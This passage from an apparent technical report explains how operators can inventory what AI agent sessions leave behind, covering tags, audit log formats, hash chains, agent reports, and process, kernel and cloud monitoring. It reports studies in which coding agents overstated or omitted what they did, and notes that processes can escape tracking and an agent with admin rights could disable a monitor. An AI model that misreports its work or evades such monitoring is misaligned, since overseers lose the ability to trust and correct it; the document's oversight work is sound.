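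An operator can find most of the resources the search missed by following links from the four it returned. The service account's record lists its keys, and the virtual machine's record shows which disk is attached. Deleting the machine may remove the link to the disk, so the operator has to list the disk beforehand. Preventing the gaps is better still. Many providers will tag a disk if the request explicitly specifies it, and a deployment script can create the log group itself, with a tag, before the job runs.

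A resource can also have the wrong tag. If the deployment script that Dana's agent wrote has S-0412 hardcoded, and another agent reuses the script in March, the new resources will carry the old session's number. They would pass a rule that only requires a session tag, but fail one that compares the tag with the login. Scripts should read the session number from the environment each time they run.

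Yan and colleagues found a more serious kind of wrong label. Six of their pods were marked as unable to send traffic out, but all six reached the internet. The label and the network rules came from separate pieces of software, and only one patched version of the software that created the pods installed the rules. The service now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Similarly, a tag such as `temporary = yes` is useful only if a program deletes what carries it.

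Creation paths that skip the tagger are harder to notice, because everything on the normal path looks right. The Amazon service had an optional pool that kept sandboxes ready for use. When the pool returned certain errors, the software created a sandbox directly. In one set of training runs, this fallback was used for 2,361 gradings (tests of an agent's work), or 4.3% of the total. Those sandboxes did not count towards the pool's limit, and they lacked the access token that protected sandboxes in the pool. They would also have lacked any session tag that only the pool applied.

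An agent can likewise bypass a tagging harness by running a script that calls the provider directly. A rule at the provider applies to every request in the account, so it still catches that one. The rule doesn't apply in accounts the company doesn't govern, which matters now that Claude Code can open new AWS accounts through tool calls.

### Owner references and the Sandman case

The last part of the metadata block above is an owner reference, which marks one Kubernetes object as belonging to another. When someone deletes the owner, Kubernetes normally deletes the objects that belong to it, a process called garbage collection. The reference includes the owner's unique ID as well as its name, so a new object with the same name does not become the owner of the old one's dependants. In the example, the owner is a small record that represents the session, and deleting it would also delete the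 pod.

Yan and colleagues report that their service created 3.13 million sandboxes, each a pod, for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026. The training software requested the pods and the models then worked inside them, so in this report's terms the pods are residue that the harness made.

The leak came from requests that the caller abandoned. The training software requests a pod, and Kubernetes accepts. Before the pod is ready, the caller times out or cancels, which also stops its cleanup code. The pod still starts, but the caller is no longer waiting for it. Meanwhile, the caller tries again and gets a second pod.

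In a stress test, one job had 13,516 pods over its life, according to job logs and Kubernetes' audit records. The manager program deleted 7,612 of them. The other 5,904, or 44%, remained until garbage collection removed them when the job ended. Agents could still have been legitimately using up to 1,723 of those, so at least 4,181 were excess near the end of the job. Yan and colleagues put the computing time lost in the episode at no more than 974 to 1,347 GPU-hours, depending on how they calculated the limit.

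The team had adopted owner references to clean up pods that jobs left behind at teardown. Each sandbox lists the training job's pod as its owner, so Kubernetes can delete the sandbox even if the training software has crashed and has no list of what it created. In one check, Kubernetes removed an orphaned pod about 11 seconds after its owner disappeared. But owner references do nothing while the owner still exists, so the surplus pods in the stress test could keep occupying machines until the job ended.

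To stop the leak itself, the team made the component that sends a request responsible for completing it, even if the caller has gone. The component then either keeps the pod for later use or deletes it. Each request carries a unique identifier, which Kubernetes stores with the pod. If the reply is an error, the component looks up the pod by name and deletes it only if the identifier matches.

Any cleanup that deletes by name can delete something that belongs to another owner, and the ownership check prevents this. The researchers tested a simpler version that deleted the pod after any error, when another owner already had a pod of the same name. It deleted the other owner's pod in all 40 trials. With the ownership check, that pod survived in all 40.

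Results since then are good but don't cover every case. The final version left no pod without an owner in 1,000 trials against a simulated Kubernetes, in 25 trials on a real cluster, or in a short training run that created 1,281 pods. In a separate test, clients of several systems each requested 300 sandboxes and cancelled many of the requests at random moments. Sandman and agent-sandbox left nothing running, while OpenSandbox left 191 sandboxes running from 215 cancelled requests. OpenSandbox normally deletes a sandbox after ten minutes, but the researchers had set its limit to four hours, and they had spent more effort tuning their own system.

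Owner references suit artifacts that should be deleted along with the session. They would be a poor choice for Dana's nightly job, which has to outlast the session that created it. They also don't work for anything Kubernetes doesn't manage, such as her supplier's mailbox. Tags work better for artifacts that stay, because a tag preserves the link to the session without making the artifact depend on it.

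Sandman does not regularly search for pods that carry its label but whose job is no longer running, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that kinds of leaks they haven't yet discovered could therefore go unnoticed. Such a search would take one label query and a comparison with the jobs still running, but it would miss any pod that some unknown path had created without the label.

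## What agent logs and agent reports record

The harness's log covers artifacts that a search by tag misses, because every tool call passes through the harness. In Dana's session, it would include the email and the bug comment, which no search of the company's cloud account could find. Agents also usually finish with a written report, which is the only record many people read. Both are good starting points for an inventory, but they describe what the agent did, so somebody still has to work out what it left behind.

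### One log entry, field by field

Vendors record agents' actions in different formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and may never become a standard. Each record has 12 mandatory fields, shown below for tool call 57, in which Dana's agent ran the deployment script. The values are invented and the identifiers are shortened.

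| Field | Value for call 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | 5d0c… | Unique identifier of this entry |
| `timestamp` | 2026-11-12T15:42:08Z | When the event occurred |
| `agent_id` | urn:agent:coder.example | The agent instance |
| `agent_version` | 3.1.0 | Version of the agent's software |
| `session_id` | b71e… | The session, which the company knows as S-0412 |
| `action_type` | tool_call | One of seven types, which include delegations and errors |
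| `action_detail` | Tool: shell; parameters hash: 9f2c… | The tool, and a hash of what the agent sent to it |
| `outcome` | success | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | L1 | How far anyone has verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| `record_phase` | post_execution | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| `parent_record_id` | 5d0b… | The entry before this one |
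| `prev_hash` | c83e… | A hash of the entry before this one |

An entry's outcome can be understood only together with its phase. "Success" means the agent had permission to go ahead if the entry was written before the action, and that the action worked if it was written afterwards. An operator who lists an artifact for every "success" may therefore include some that never existed.

The `action_detail` field in Sharif's format records a tool's parameters only as a hash, to protect privacy. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it can't practically be reversed to recover that data. The entry therefore shows that the agent used the shell but not that it ran `deploy.sh`. An inventory needs the original text, which operators must keep in a separate store with its own access controls, linked by `record_id`. Hashing also protects privacy less than Sharif suggests, because anyone who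 can guess a short command can hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

The mandatory fields have no place for Dana either. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues does have one, according to API Evangelist, a site that covers standards for online services. The site lists the draft's minimum audit fields as the agent's authenticated identifier, the person it acts for, the resource, the access decision, an identifier that links related records, and the security or risk state behind the decision. The resource is the closest of these to an artifact, but in an access log it may be the service that the agent asked to use, not the new server that resulted.

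The IETF's criticism of isolated audit events comes from a draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which proposes four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts and approvals, action records hold what the agent did, delegation records hold hand-overs to other agents, and authorization transition records hold changes in permissions. A shared trace number links them. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, so the service's records can confirm or contradict the agent's. The design doesn't depend on the agent being honest, but it has no way to handle a service that refuses to record what happened.

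Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample action record includes the agent, the user, the target `calendar.service` and the operation `create_event`. It doesn't identify the event that the agent created, so anyone who wanted to delete the event would have to look for it in the calendar. They also recommend that records refer to a tool's output by its hash, which would hide the event's identifier even if the service had returned one. Using a hash is understandable because tool output often contains personal data, but it removes the part of the record that is most useful for an inventory.

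Some platforms now show such records to their customers. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, introduced its *AI audit event report* as a beta in version 19.1, off by default. The report covers the agents built into GitLab. The owner of a company's top-level group sees one row per session, with the type of agent, the project, the number of events and the start time. Opening a row shows the session's events in order, each with details of its target. GitLab labels the page "Agent artifacts", but uses "artifacts" to mean the sessions' audit records. A company that wants a list of what the agents made has to assemble it from the events' targets.

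### Turning a log of actions into a list of artifacts

To make an inventory from a log, an operator first collects every entry for the session and its sub-agents. Searching for one session number may not be enough, because in Sharif's format, work that runs in parallel gets its own session number, which a delegation entry in the parent session must refer to. The operator then sets aside the calls that only read something and records what each remaining call created, changed or deleted.

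Dana's session had 12 calls that changed something. The agent wrote or edited three workspace files, saved the memory note, ran a test, started the background server, made two commits, opened the pull request, ran the deployment script, sent the email and posted the comment. Suppose the harness logged 11 of these and missed the memory note, which it saved through a built-in function that skips the logger. Suppose also that it kept the results from its file, commit and message tools, but only the command for shell calls.

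The company can identify nine artifacts from those 11 entries: the three files, the server, the two commits, the pull request, the email and the comment. The entry for call 57 contains only `./deploy.sh`. That script created the virtual machine, the bucket, the scheduled job, the service account and its key, and the provider added a disk. None of these six artifacts appears in the log.

The log contains the call that wrote the script, so the company could read the script to see what it was meant to create. The script's output is better evidence, because the script may have stopped halfway or run with different settings. If the harness had kept the output, and the script had printed an identifier for each thing it requested, the company could add five artifacts, for a total of 14. The script might also print the secret key, so the harness should remove secrets before it stores the output.

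The other six artifacts are the memory note, the test output, the session database, the server's child process, the disk and the log group. The company can find them only by examining the computer and the cloud account directly.

### Measuring what a log covers

*Auditable Agents* divides log quality into five properties. A log can lack any one of them and still have the other four, but an auditor needs all five to reach a defensible verdict.

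| Property | What the auditor must be able to establish | In Dana's session |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It emailed a key to the supplier |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, such as retries and approvals | Whether a filter had blocked an earlier version of the email |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with the rules | Whether agents may send keys outside the company |
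| Responsibility attribution | Who was behind it | Dana, through the coding agent |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is unchanged | Whether anyone edited the entry for the email afterwards |

The first property has two measures. Action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant steps that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of the needed details recorded for the steps that appear.

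```
ACR = |{s in S_rel : F(s) is not empty}| / |S_rel|

RF  = (1 / |S_cov|) × sum over s in S_cov of
      |F_obs(s) ∩ F(s)| / |F_obs(s)|
```

Here `S_rel` is the set of relevant steps, `F(s)` is the set of details about step `s` that someone can recover from the record, and `S_cov` is the set of relevant steps with at least one recoverable detail. `F_obs(s)` is the smallest set of details needed to reconstruct what step `s` did to the outside world.

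If the relevant steps in Dana's session are the 12 calls that changed something, ACR is 11/12, or 0.92, because the log has 11 of them. If each step needs four details (the time, the tool, the arguments and the result), eight of the recorded steps have all four. The three shell commands lack only the result, so they have three out of four. RF is therefore (8 × 1 + 3 × 0.75) / 11, or 0.93.

So a log can score above 0.9 on both measures and still identify only nine of the session's 20 artifacts. If the company added a fifth needed detail, the identifiers of everything the step created, the three shell commands would lack that too, but RF would fall only to 0.89. The formula gives every step equal weight, so a deployment that produced six artifacts counts the same as a single comment. An operator who wants to measure an inventory should count artifacts instead.

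Calculating ACR also requires the true number of relevant steps, which has to come from a source other than the log. A company that took the total from the log would count 11 steps, find all 11 in the log and report perfect coverage, even if the log had missed others.

Policy checks depend on which fields the log's format includes. *Auditable Agents* proves that if a field that a rule needs is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", because a check cannot use a field that isn't there. Logging more events in the same format doesn't help.

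Suppose the company forbids agents to send a key outside the company without approval. Checking this rule requires knowing who received the message, whether it contained a key, and whether anyone approved sending it. Sharif's format hashes the tool's parameters, including the recipient and the message contents, so the log alone could not be used to determine whether call 88 broke the rule. Similarly, a log without server identifiers could not be used to check a rule that agents' servers must be deleted within 30 days. Software that checks such rules needs to report when the log lacks the necessary information, because otherwise a missing field can be mistaken for compliance.

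Checking and recording each tool call appears to slow an agent only slightly. *Auditable Agents* uses results from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's rules and writes a signed record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis records who made a call more reliably than it records the whole chain of delegation behind the call. The researchers, who built Aegis themselves, have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, and they give no guidance on what score is good enough.

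### Hash chains, signatures and the Agent Flight Recorder

A log is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it. *Auditable Agents* grades a log's protection on four levels. Level 0 has no protection, at level 1 nobody can delete or reorder entries, at level 2 hashes link the entries in a chain, and at level 3 the entries also carry digital signatures. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

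In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Here is a log of three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
Entry 1   session S-0412 starts        prev_hash: none
Entry 2   agent runs ./deploy.sh       prev_hash: a41c  (hash of entry 1)
Entry 3   agent emails the supplier    prev_hash: 7be0  (hash of entry 2)
```

If someone later changes entry 2 to `./test.sh`, its hash changes too, say to e95d, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be0. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will see that the chain breaks between entries 2 and 3. Sharif's format puts each entry into a standard form before hashing it, so that a harmless change in field order doesn't look like tampering.

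A forger who controls the whole file can repair the chain by writing e95d into entry 3. This is harder if the recorder signs each entry with a private key, because the forger would need that key too. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Sharif lets an agent write and sign its own records at the lowest trust levels, but at higher levels a separate component should write them and sign with its own key. Using a separate component is safer at any level, since an agent with access to the signing key could sign a false entry. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because someone could have edited it before then.

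The last entry in a hash chain needs separate protection, because if someone deletes it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those made to the final event.

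Their recorder closes the gap by sealing events in batches of 100. It hashes the events in a batch, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, called the Merkle root, remains. With sealed batches, the recorder caught every edit, deletion and reordering. It then publishes a value derived from each root on a public blockchain, which guards against an operator showing different versions of the log to different auditors. The researchers estimated that publishing would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, against $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Dana's company would not need to publish on a blockchain, because the researchers consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party.

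Each event in the Flight Recorder has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of the code involved, and any delegation from another agent. The effects part can hold the tool's reply or a comparison of the system before and after the action, so an inventory should start there. Separate fields also make searching more reliable. In a test with planted failures, a text search for one policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the right field returned only that event. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with plain text logs, so the benefit over a mature logging product is probably smaller.

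The recorder guarantees that nobody can alter, delete or reorder recorded events without detection, as long as the published values and copies of the events survive. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. In the three-entry example, if the harness had never written entry 2, the email's entry would contain a41c and the chain would pass every check. The guarantee also ends when an attacker takes over the machine, since the attacker can send the recorder false events from then on.

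Lawful deletion can also leave gaps. When someone has a right to have their data erased, Sharif's format replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the old entry's hash so the chain still verifies. The details of the action are lost, though the artifact may still exist. An operator should therefore copy the artifact's location and means of removal into the inventory before erasing the log entry.

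### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The agent that Chan and colleagues imagined screening job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but Dana's agent almost certainly would not.

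The obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Sharif's August 2026 draft still gives that date. The 2026 amendment postponed the obligation to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 12 leaves most of the log design to the provider. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Sharif's compliance checklist wrongly presents these four items as general requirements. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. It also doesn't require a list of what the system created, or a check that the log is complete.

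Other articles of the Act require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. A server or an access key can easily last longer, so a company could meet the legal minimum and still lose the only record of where an artifact came from.

### What the agent's own report leaves out

Dana's agent might finish by reporting that the sales report now runs every night in the cloud, that the tests passed, and that it has asked the supplier to upload prices to the new bucket. Dana could use this summary to list the scheduled job, the bucket and the email, but she would not learn from it that the email contained a key.

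*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents' reports omit. The researchers gave agents 37 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Each agent investigated the fault, fixed it, tested the fix and assessed the remaining risks, and the researchers took a snapshot after each stage. A model wrote questions about facts in the full record, which included tool output and the agent's reasoning, and the researchers kept 4,799 of the questions. A model then answered each question twice, once from the agent's reports and once from the full record.

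Readers recovered 52.0% of the answers from the reports, 73.6% from everything that had appeared on the terminal, and 92.7% from the full record. The questions came from the full record, so its figure was bound to be high, and the figure for the reports is more informative. The gap between the reports and the full record was still 34.8 points after the final stage of 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, so failed work does not account for all of it.

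The most common problem was that reports mentioned facts without enough detail. In one task, an agent created two test scripts, `fake_psql.py` and `e2e_check.py`. Its report referred to a fake psql test but did not identify the scripts or explain what each one did. For an inventory, this is nearly as bad as leaving the scripts out, because people need to know which file to delete.

Xu and colleagues used models to write the questions and mark most of the answers, and they did not choose the 37 tasks at random. A separate set of questions, written and marked by a different model, gave a similar gap of 39.8 points. The questions covered all kinds of facts about the work, so 52.0% is not the share of artifacts that a typical report would list.

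Reports can also be wrong about what they include. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the researchers do not offer the figure as an estimate for coding agents in general. The figure also excludes omissions, which Xu and colleagues studied.

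Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. Some of these errors would carry over into an inventory based on agents' reports. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. Another reported "Done" after pushing its changes to a new branch in a project's main repository, although the pull request followed a branch in a contributor's own copy. Someone relying on that report would look for the changes in the wrong place and might never notice the extra branch.

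Such errors take time to sort out. After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent activity. Yang and colleagues therefore built FaithDetector, which uses a model to compare each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to find them. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91% were unfaithful.

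In one disputed case, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. For an inventory, it is better to check whether the file is on disk.

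Operators can get more information from an agent by asking for specific things before the session ends. When Xu and colleagues questioned the agents directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. For facts that a reader could not infer, the original reports supported only 1.7% of the answers. Adding an ordinary summary raised this to 3.1%, and adding one that covered specified categories of information raised it to 60.2%, though that summary was longer. So Dana would do better to ask for every file, process, account, credential, cloud resource and message, with identifiers, than to ask what the agent did. The answer would still be a declaration to check against other records, and it could not include the log group, which the agent never saw.

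## Recording an agent's effects from outside

The company can still find the six artifacts that even a fuller harness log would miss, because an artifact exists whether or not anybody recorded the step that made it.

The simplest method is to list the files before and after the session. Tracking processes requires a program that runs throughout the session, and recording events inside the operating system usually requires administrator rights as well. Outside observation is generally better at showing that something changed than at showing which agent changed it.

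### Comparing files before and after

On Linux, one command can compute a hash of every file in the chosen folders and save the list:

```
find /work /home/dana -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2 > /audit/before.txt
```

After the session, the operator runs the command again, saves the result as `after.txt` and compares the two lists. For Dana's session, part of the comparison might look like this, with the hashes cut short:

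```
< 41c2  /work/report/config.yml
> 9be7  /work/report/config.yml
> 07d1  /work/report/deploy.sh
> e35a  /home/dana/.coder/memory.md
```

A line with `<` comes from the first list and a line with `>` from the second. The configuration file has both, so it changed during the session. The deployment script and memory note have only `>` lines, so they are new. A deleted file would have only a `<` line. Both lists belong in a folder that the agent cannot write to.

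This comparison would reveal eight of the ten artifacts on the office computer, including the memory note, the test output and the session database. The two commits would appear as new files in the repository's hidden `.git` folder, though the repository's own history is easier to read. The comparison would miss the remaining two artifacts because they are running processes, which a list of files does not include.

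Comparing file hashes is safer than comparing file sizes. If the agent changes the report's start time from 09:00 to 03:00, the configuration file stays the same size. Yu and colleagues at first compared only sizes in AgentFootprint, their benchmark of what agents leave on disk. They later checked 509 of their runs and found no edits that the size comparison had missed, but the released version hashes every file that exists before a run.

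AgentFootprint covers eight frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and 1,061 runs. In the main test, each framework used the same model and tools to answer questions about a set of documents. Five frameworks answered every question correctly and left data behind. Among those, LangGraph left the most, at 5.10 MB per task, which was 15.7 times as much as CrewAI, which left the least, at 0.32 MB. A sixth, SmolAgents, also answered every question correctly but left nothing on disk. An operator therefore can't tell how much data an agent left behind by looking at how well it did the task.

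LangGraph stores so much data because it saves the conversation so far at every step. In a separate stress test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, and LangGraph retained an average of 323 MB.

The files may also be in an unexpected place. In ten of the tasks, the agent had to save a finished file in a shared workspace. The InfiAgent framework produced the right content every time but saved it in its own folder under the home directory. Somebody who listed only the workspace would have missed both the requested result and the residue.

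Much of the residue is a record of the work. Yu and colleagues measured a task in a company's supply-chain quoting system that kept 131 MB of data, of which 2.6 MB was delivered work. Input files and reference material took up 49.2 MB, and the framework's residue took up 79.2 MB, nearly all of it traces and logs. The task was unusually large, as the median for the eight tasks measured there was 715 KB.

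Audit records therefore need entries in the inventory too, especially because they may contain customer data or access keys. Deleting them early would destroy evidence, but good records can be small. OpenAI's Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB per task, almost the same as CrewAI. Yu and colleagues could use the SDK's records to reconstruct the conversation behind every model call they checked, but CrewAI's files did not separate one call from the next.

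In a fresh sandbox, any new file must have come from the run. Attribution is harder on Dana's computer, because her browser, her mail program and automatic updates may change thousands of files in three hours, and a hash does not identify the program that wrote a file. Running the agent under its own user account helps, since the operating system records an owner for each file.

Snapshots also miss anything outside the chosen folders. AgentFootprint leaves out the system's temporary directories and any data a framework sends to a remote service. The researchers turned off one framework's hosted tracing, which would have uploaded task content to another company. A background process can also keep writing after the second snapshot, so the operator should deal with leftover processes first or take another snapshot later.

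If nobody took a snapshot beforehand, an operator can still look for files that AI tools are known to leave. Binalyze's *AI Artifacts* describes a forensic collector for macOS that searches home and development folders for these tools' settings, transcripts and databases. The collector records each file's path, hash, size and modification time. This kind of search might find the session database, but it would not pick out the report script, which looks like any other script.

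### Following processes

Linux gives every process a number and records the number of its parent, normally the process that started it. Suppose the background server in Dana's session started its child through a short-lived helper:

```
process   parent   program
410       300      harness
502       410      background server (no. 7)
503       502      helper
504       503      detached child (no. 8)
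```

An operator can follow the parent numbers from the harness to the other three processes. When the helper exits, Linux gives process 504 a new parent, usually process 1, which starts when the computer boots. Process 504 keeps running, but its parent number no longer links it to the harness. Programmers often do this deliberately so that a service will outlive the terminal that started it. The server loses its link in the same way when the harness exits, so a tracker has to record the tree while the session is running.

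*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) describes a program that runs several coding agents on one computer and records each agent's processes once a second. If a recorded process later appears outside the agent's process tree, MemMux reports an escape. When an operator stops an agent, MemMux signals every process in the tree while the top process is still alive, because its children's parent process IDs change as soon as it dies.

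To test the cleanup, Muku started ten scripted stand-ins for agents, each with one child process, and then shut them down. Killing only the top processes left all ten children running ten seconds later, using 303 MiB of memory in total. No children were left running after shutdown with MemMux or with tmux, a widely used program for managing terminal sessions. Muku also stopped three real Claude Code sessions in the middle of their work. Killing only the top processes left three other processes running and 525 MiB in use, while MemMux and tmux again left nothing.

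So tmux is good enough for ordinary cleanup, and MemMux's advantage is finding detached processes. When the ten stand-ins each detached a process, MemMux reported all ten, whereas tmux cannot detect them. The test was fairly easy, because each detached process ran for several seconds. If a process detaches before MemMux first records it, MemMux never connects it to the agent, however long it runs. Checking more often would narrow this gap but use more processor time, and with ten agents MemMux already used 2.7%, above its 2% target. Muku suggests recording each process when it starts instead.

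A coding agent's own stop command can leave processes behind too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tried to stop background tasks in three coding tools, with five runs for each:

| Tool | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | It reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under process 1 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | It stopped the right process |
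| Gemini CLI (Google) | It could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and its list gave the number of a surrounding shell instead of the process |

The test shows that an operator should check the computer's process list as well as the agent's task list. It covered the stop command, so it doesn't show what each tool leaves behind when a whole session ends. Muku saw no detached processes in the real Claude Code sessions, but that test ended whole sessions rather than single tasks.

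Even with faster checks, process tracking would miss programs that an agent starts through a service that was already running, such as the system's scheduler. The new process is the scheduler's child from the beginning, so it never appears in the agent's tree. The process list also doesn't show which files a process changed, and it covers only one computer. The virtual machine that Dana's agent rented has its own list, and the bucket and the scheduled job don't appear as processes on any machine she can examine.

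### Recording events in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start a process or use the network. eBPF is a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to these calls without changing the kernel or the agent. Before loading an eBPF program, Linux checks that it will finish and will use memory safely. The program then runs every time the call occurs, so even a process that lasts a few milliseconds leaves a record.

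System calls show what happened but not which of the model's decisions led to it. To identify the decision, the monitor also needs the model's replies, which are encrypted when sent over the internet. On the agent's own computer, eBPF can read them by attaching to the library functions that encrypt outgoing text and decrypt incoming text.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine the two kinds of record. For tool call 57 in Dana's session, the combined record might begin like this:

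```
15:42:08.12   model's reply asks for ./deploy.sh
15:42:08.33   harness (410) starts process 611: ./deploy.sh
15:42:08.36   process 611 opens config.yml
```

AgentSight infers that these events belong together because process 611 descends from the harness, started 210 milliseconds after the reply, and has a command that matches text in the reply. The time window for linking events is 100 to 500 milliseconds. A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the agent's task.

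AgentSight follows only the agent's process tree, so it misses a program that the scheduler starts after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each new prompt a number and attaching that number to the part of the program that sent the prompt. Child processes inherit the number. When a process writes a file, the file gets the number too, and any program that later opens or runs the file picks it up. Network connections can pass it on in a similar way.

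In one test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run later. When the scheduler ran the script, AgentLoupe traced the new process and its network traffic to the model exchange that had produced the script. In another test, AgentLoupe linked a command in one session to a file that an earlier session had written. For an inventory, this would help most with leftovers that become active again after everybody has forgotten the session that created them.

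Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, also pass marks through files, but do not read the model's traffic. Their monitor begins by marking the agent's process and then applies four rules:

- A new process gets the mark from its parent.
- A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
- A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
- A parent gets the mark when a marked child exits.

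Cui and colleagues express the rules as an update to a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each process and file:

```
new marks = old marks OR (old marks × C)
```

`C` is a table of zeros with a single 1, in the row of the process or file the event starts from and the column of the process or file it affects. When the marked report script writes the test output, the multiplication puts a 1 in the test output's position, and the `OR` keeps all the earlier marks.

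The formula only adds marks, so they can spread too far. Suppose a backup program on Dana's computer reads the report script. The program gets the mark, and so does every file it writes afterwards, including copies of documents that the agent never touched. The fourth rule spreads marks further, since a parent gets the mark even if it never used anything the child produced. AgentLoupe limits the problem by starting a new number with each prompt, but a backup program sends no prompts. AgentLoupe's users can also make numbers expire or exclude known sources of noise. A mark is good evidence that an item may be connected to the session, but somebody still has to decide whether the item belongs on the list.

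Agent-Warden can also lose its marks, because it keeps them in memory. They disappear when the computer restarts or when Linux discards its record of a file to free memory. A script that waits a month before it runs could easily have lost its mark. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks on disk with the files, which would add overhead. The monitor also misses network activity and two less common ways of reading and writing files, memory mapping and `io_uring`.

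*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) links commands to processes more cautiously. It checks the system at regular intervals or, on Linux, records system calls with strace, rather than using eBPF. It learns about the agent's commands from the agent software instead of from decrypted traffic. After the agent declares a command, ExecWeave looks for matching processes for up to three seconds. If exactly one matches, it records the link as inferred. If several match, it records no link, on the grounds that blaming the wrong agent can be worse than leaving the answer unknown.

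This rule can still produce a wrong link. In a constructed test, Wong and Chen removed the real process from the record and left a similar one. ExecWeave linked the command to the similar process because it was the only match. Periodic checks make this more likely, since they can miss a process that starts and ends between two checks. In that mode, ExecWeave also records file changes but not which process made them.

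The four systems' tests are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of the cost and of how much is known about accuracy:

| System | Added running time | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | 0.4% to 4.9% on three coding tasks, 2.9% on average | Three case studies, with no error rate |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5% to 8.0% on three coding tasks | Two case studies, with no error rate |
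| Agent-Warden | 0.2% to 3.5% on a scripted workload | The expected chain of events in all 120 runs of one scenario |
| ExecWeave, with periodic checks | Medians of 62.3% to 408.8% on three scripted workloads | One real agent run and some constructed tests |

Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own tasks and found an overhead of 1.7% to 4.5%, so the evidence for its low overhead does not come only from its developers. Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, which makes a monitor's overhead look smaller. ExecWeave's workloads had no such waiting, and their times included starting and stopping the monitor. But Agent-Warden's overhead was small even though its workload was also a rapid series of file and process operations. This suggests that recording events as they happen can add much less overhead than checking repeatedly.

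The evidence for accuracy is weaker. Agent-Warden's 120 runs repeated one prepared scenario on two kinds of computer, so they show that the monitor works consistently, not how often it would be right about varied work. Bao and colleagues say they have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe adds false connections or misses real ones. Until somebody does, an operator should treat these systems' connections as leads to check.

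Kernel records may also be unreliable if the agent controls the kernel. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained this control, because otherwise it could interfere with the monitor. An agent with full administrator rights may be able to turn the monitor off, so it should run without those rights.

Even a perfect kernel record covers only what happens on that computer. When Dana's agent ran the deployment script, the office computer's kernel handled an encrypted connection to the cloud provider, but the provider created the virtual machine. A monitor could in principle decrypt that traffic too and read the request, but it would still miss the log group because nobody requested it.

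### What a cloud provider's records add

Cloud providers keep two useful records of their own. An audit log lists the requests that each account has received, and a resource listing shows what the account contains now. Neither depends on the agent or its harness. Where Dana's harness recorded only `./deploy.sh`, the provider's entry for the virtual machine would usually look something like this:

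```
time:      2026-11-12T15:42:14Z
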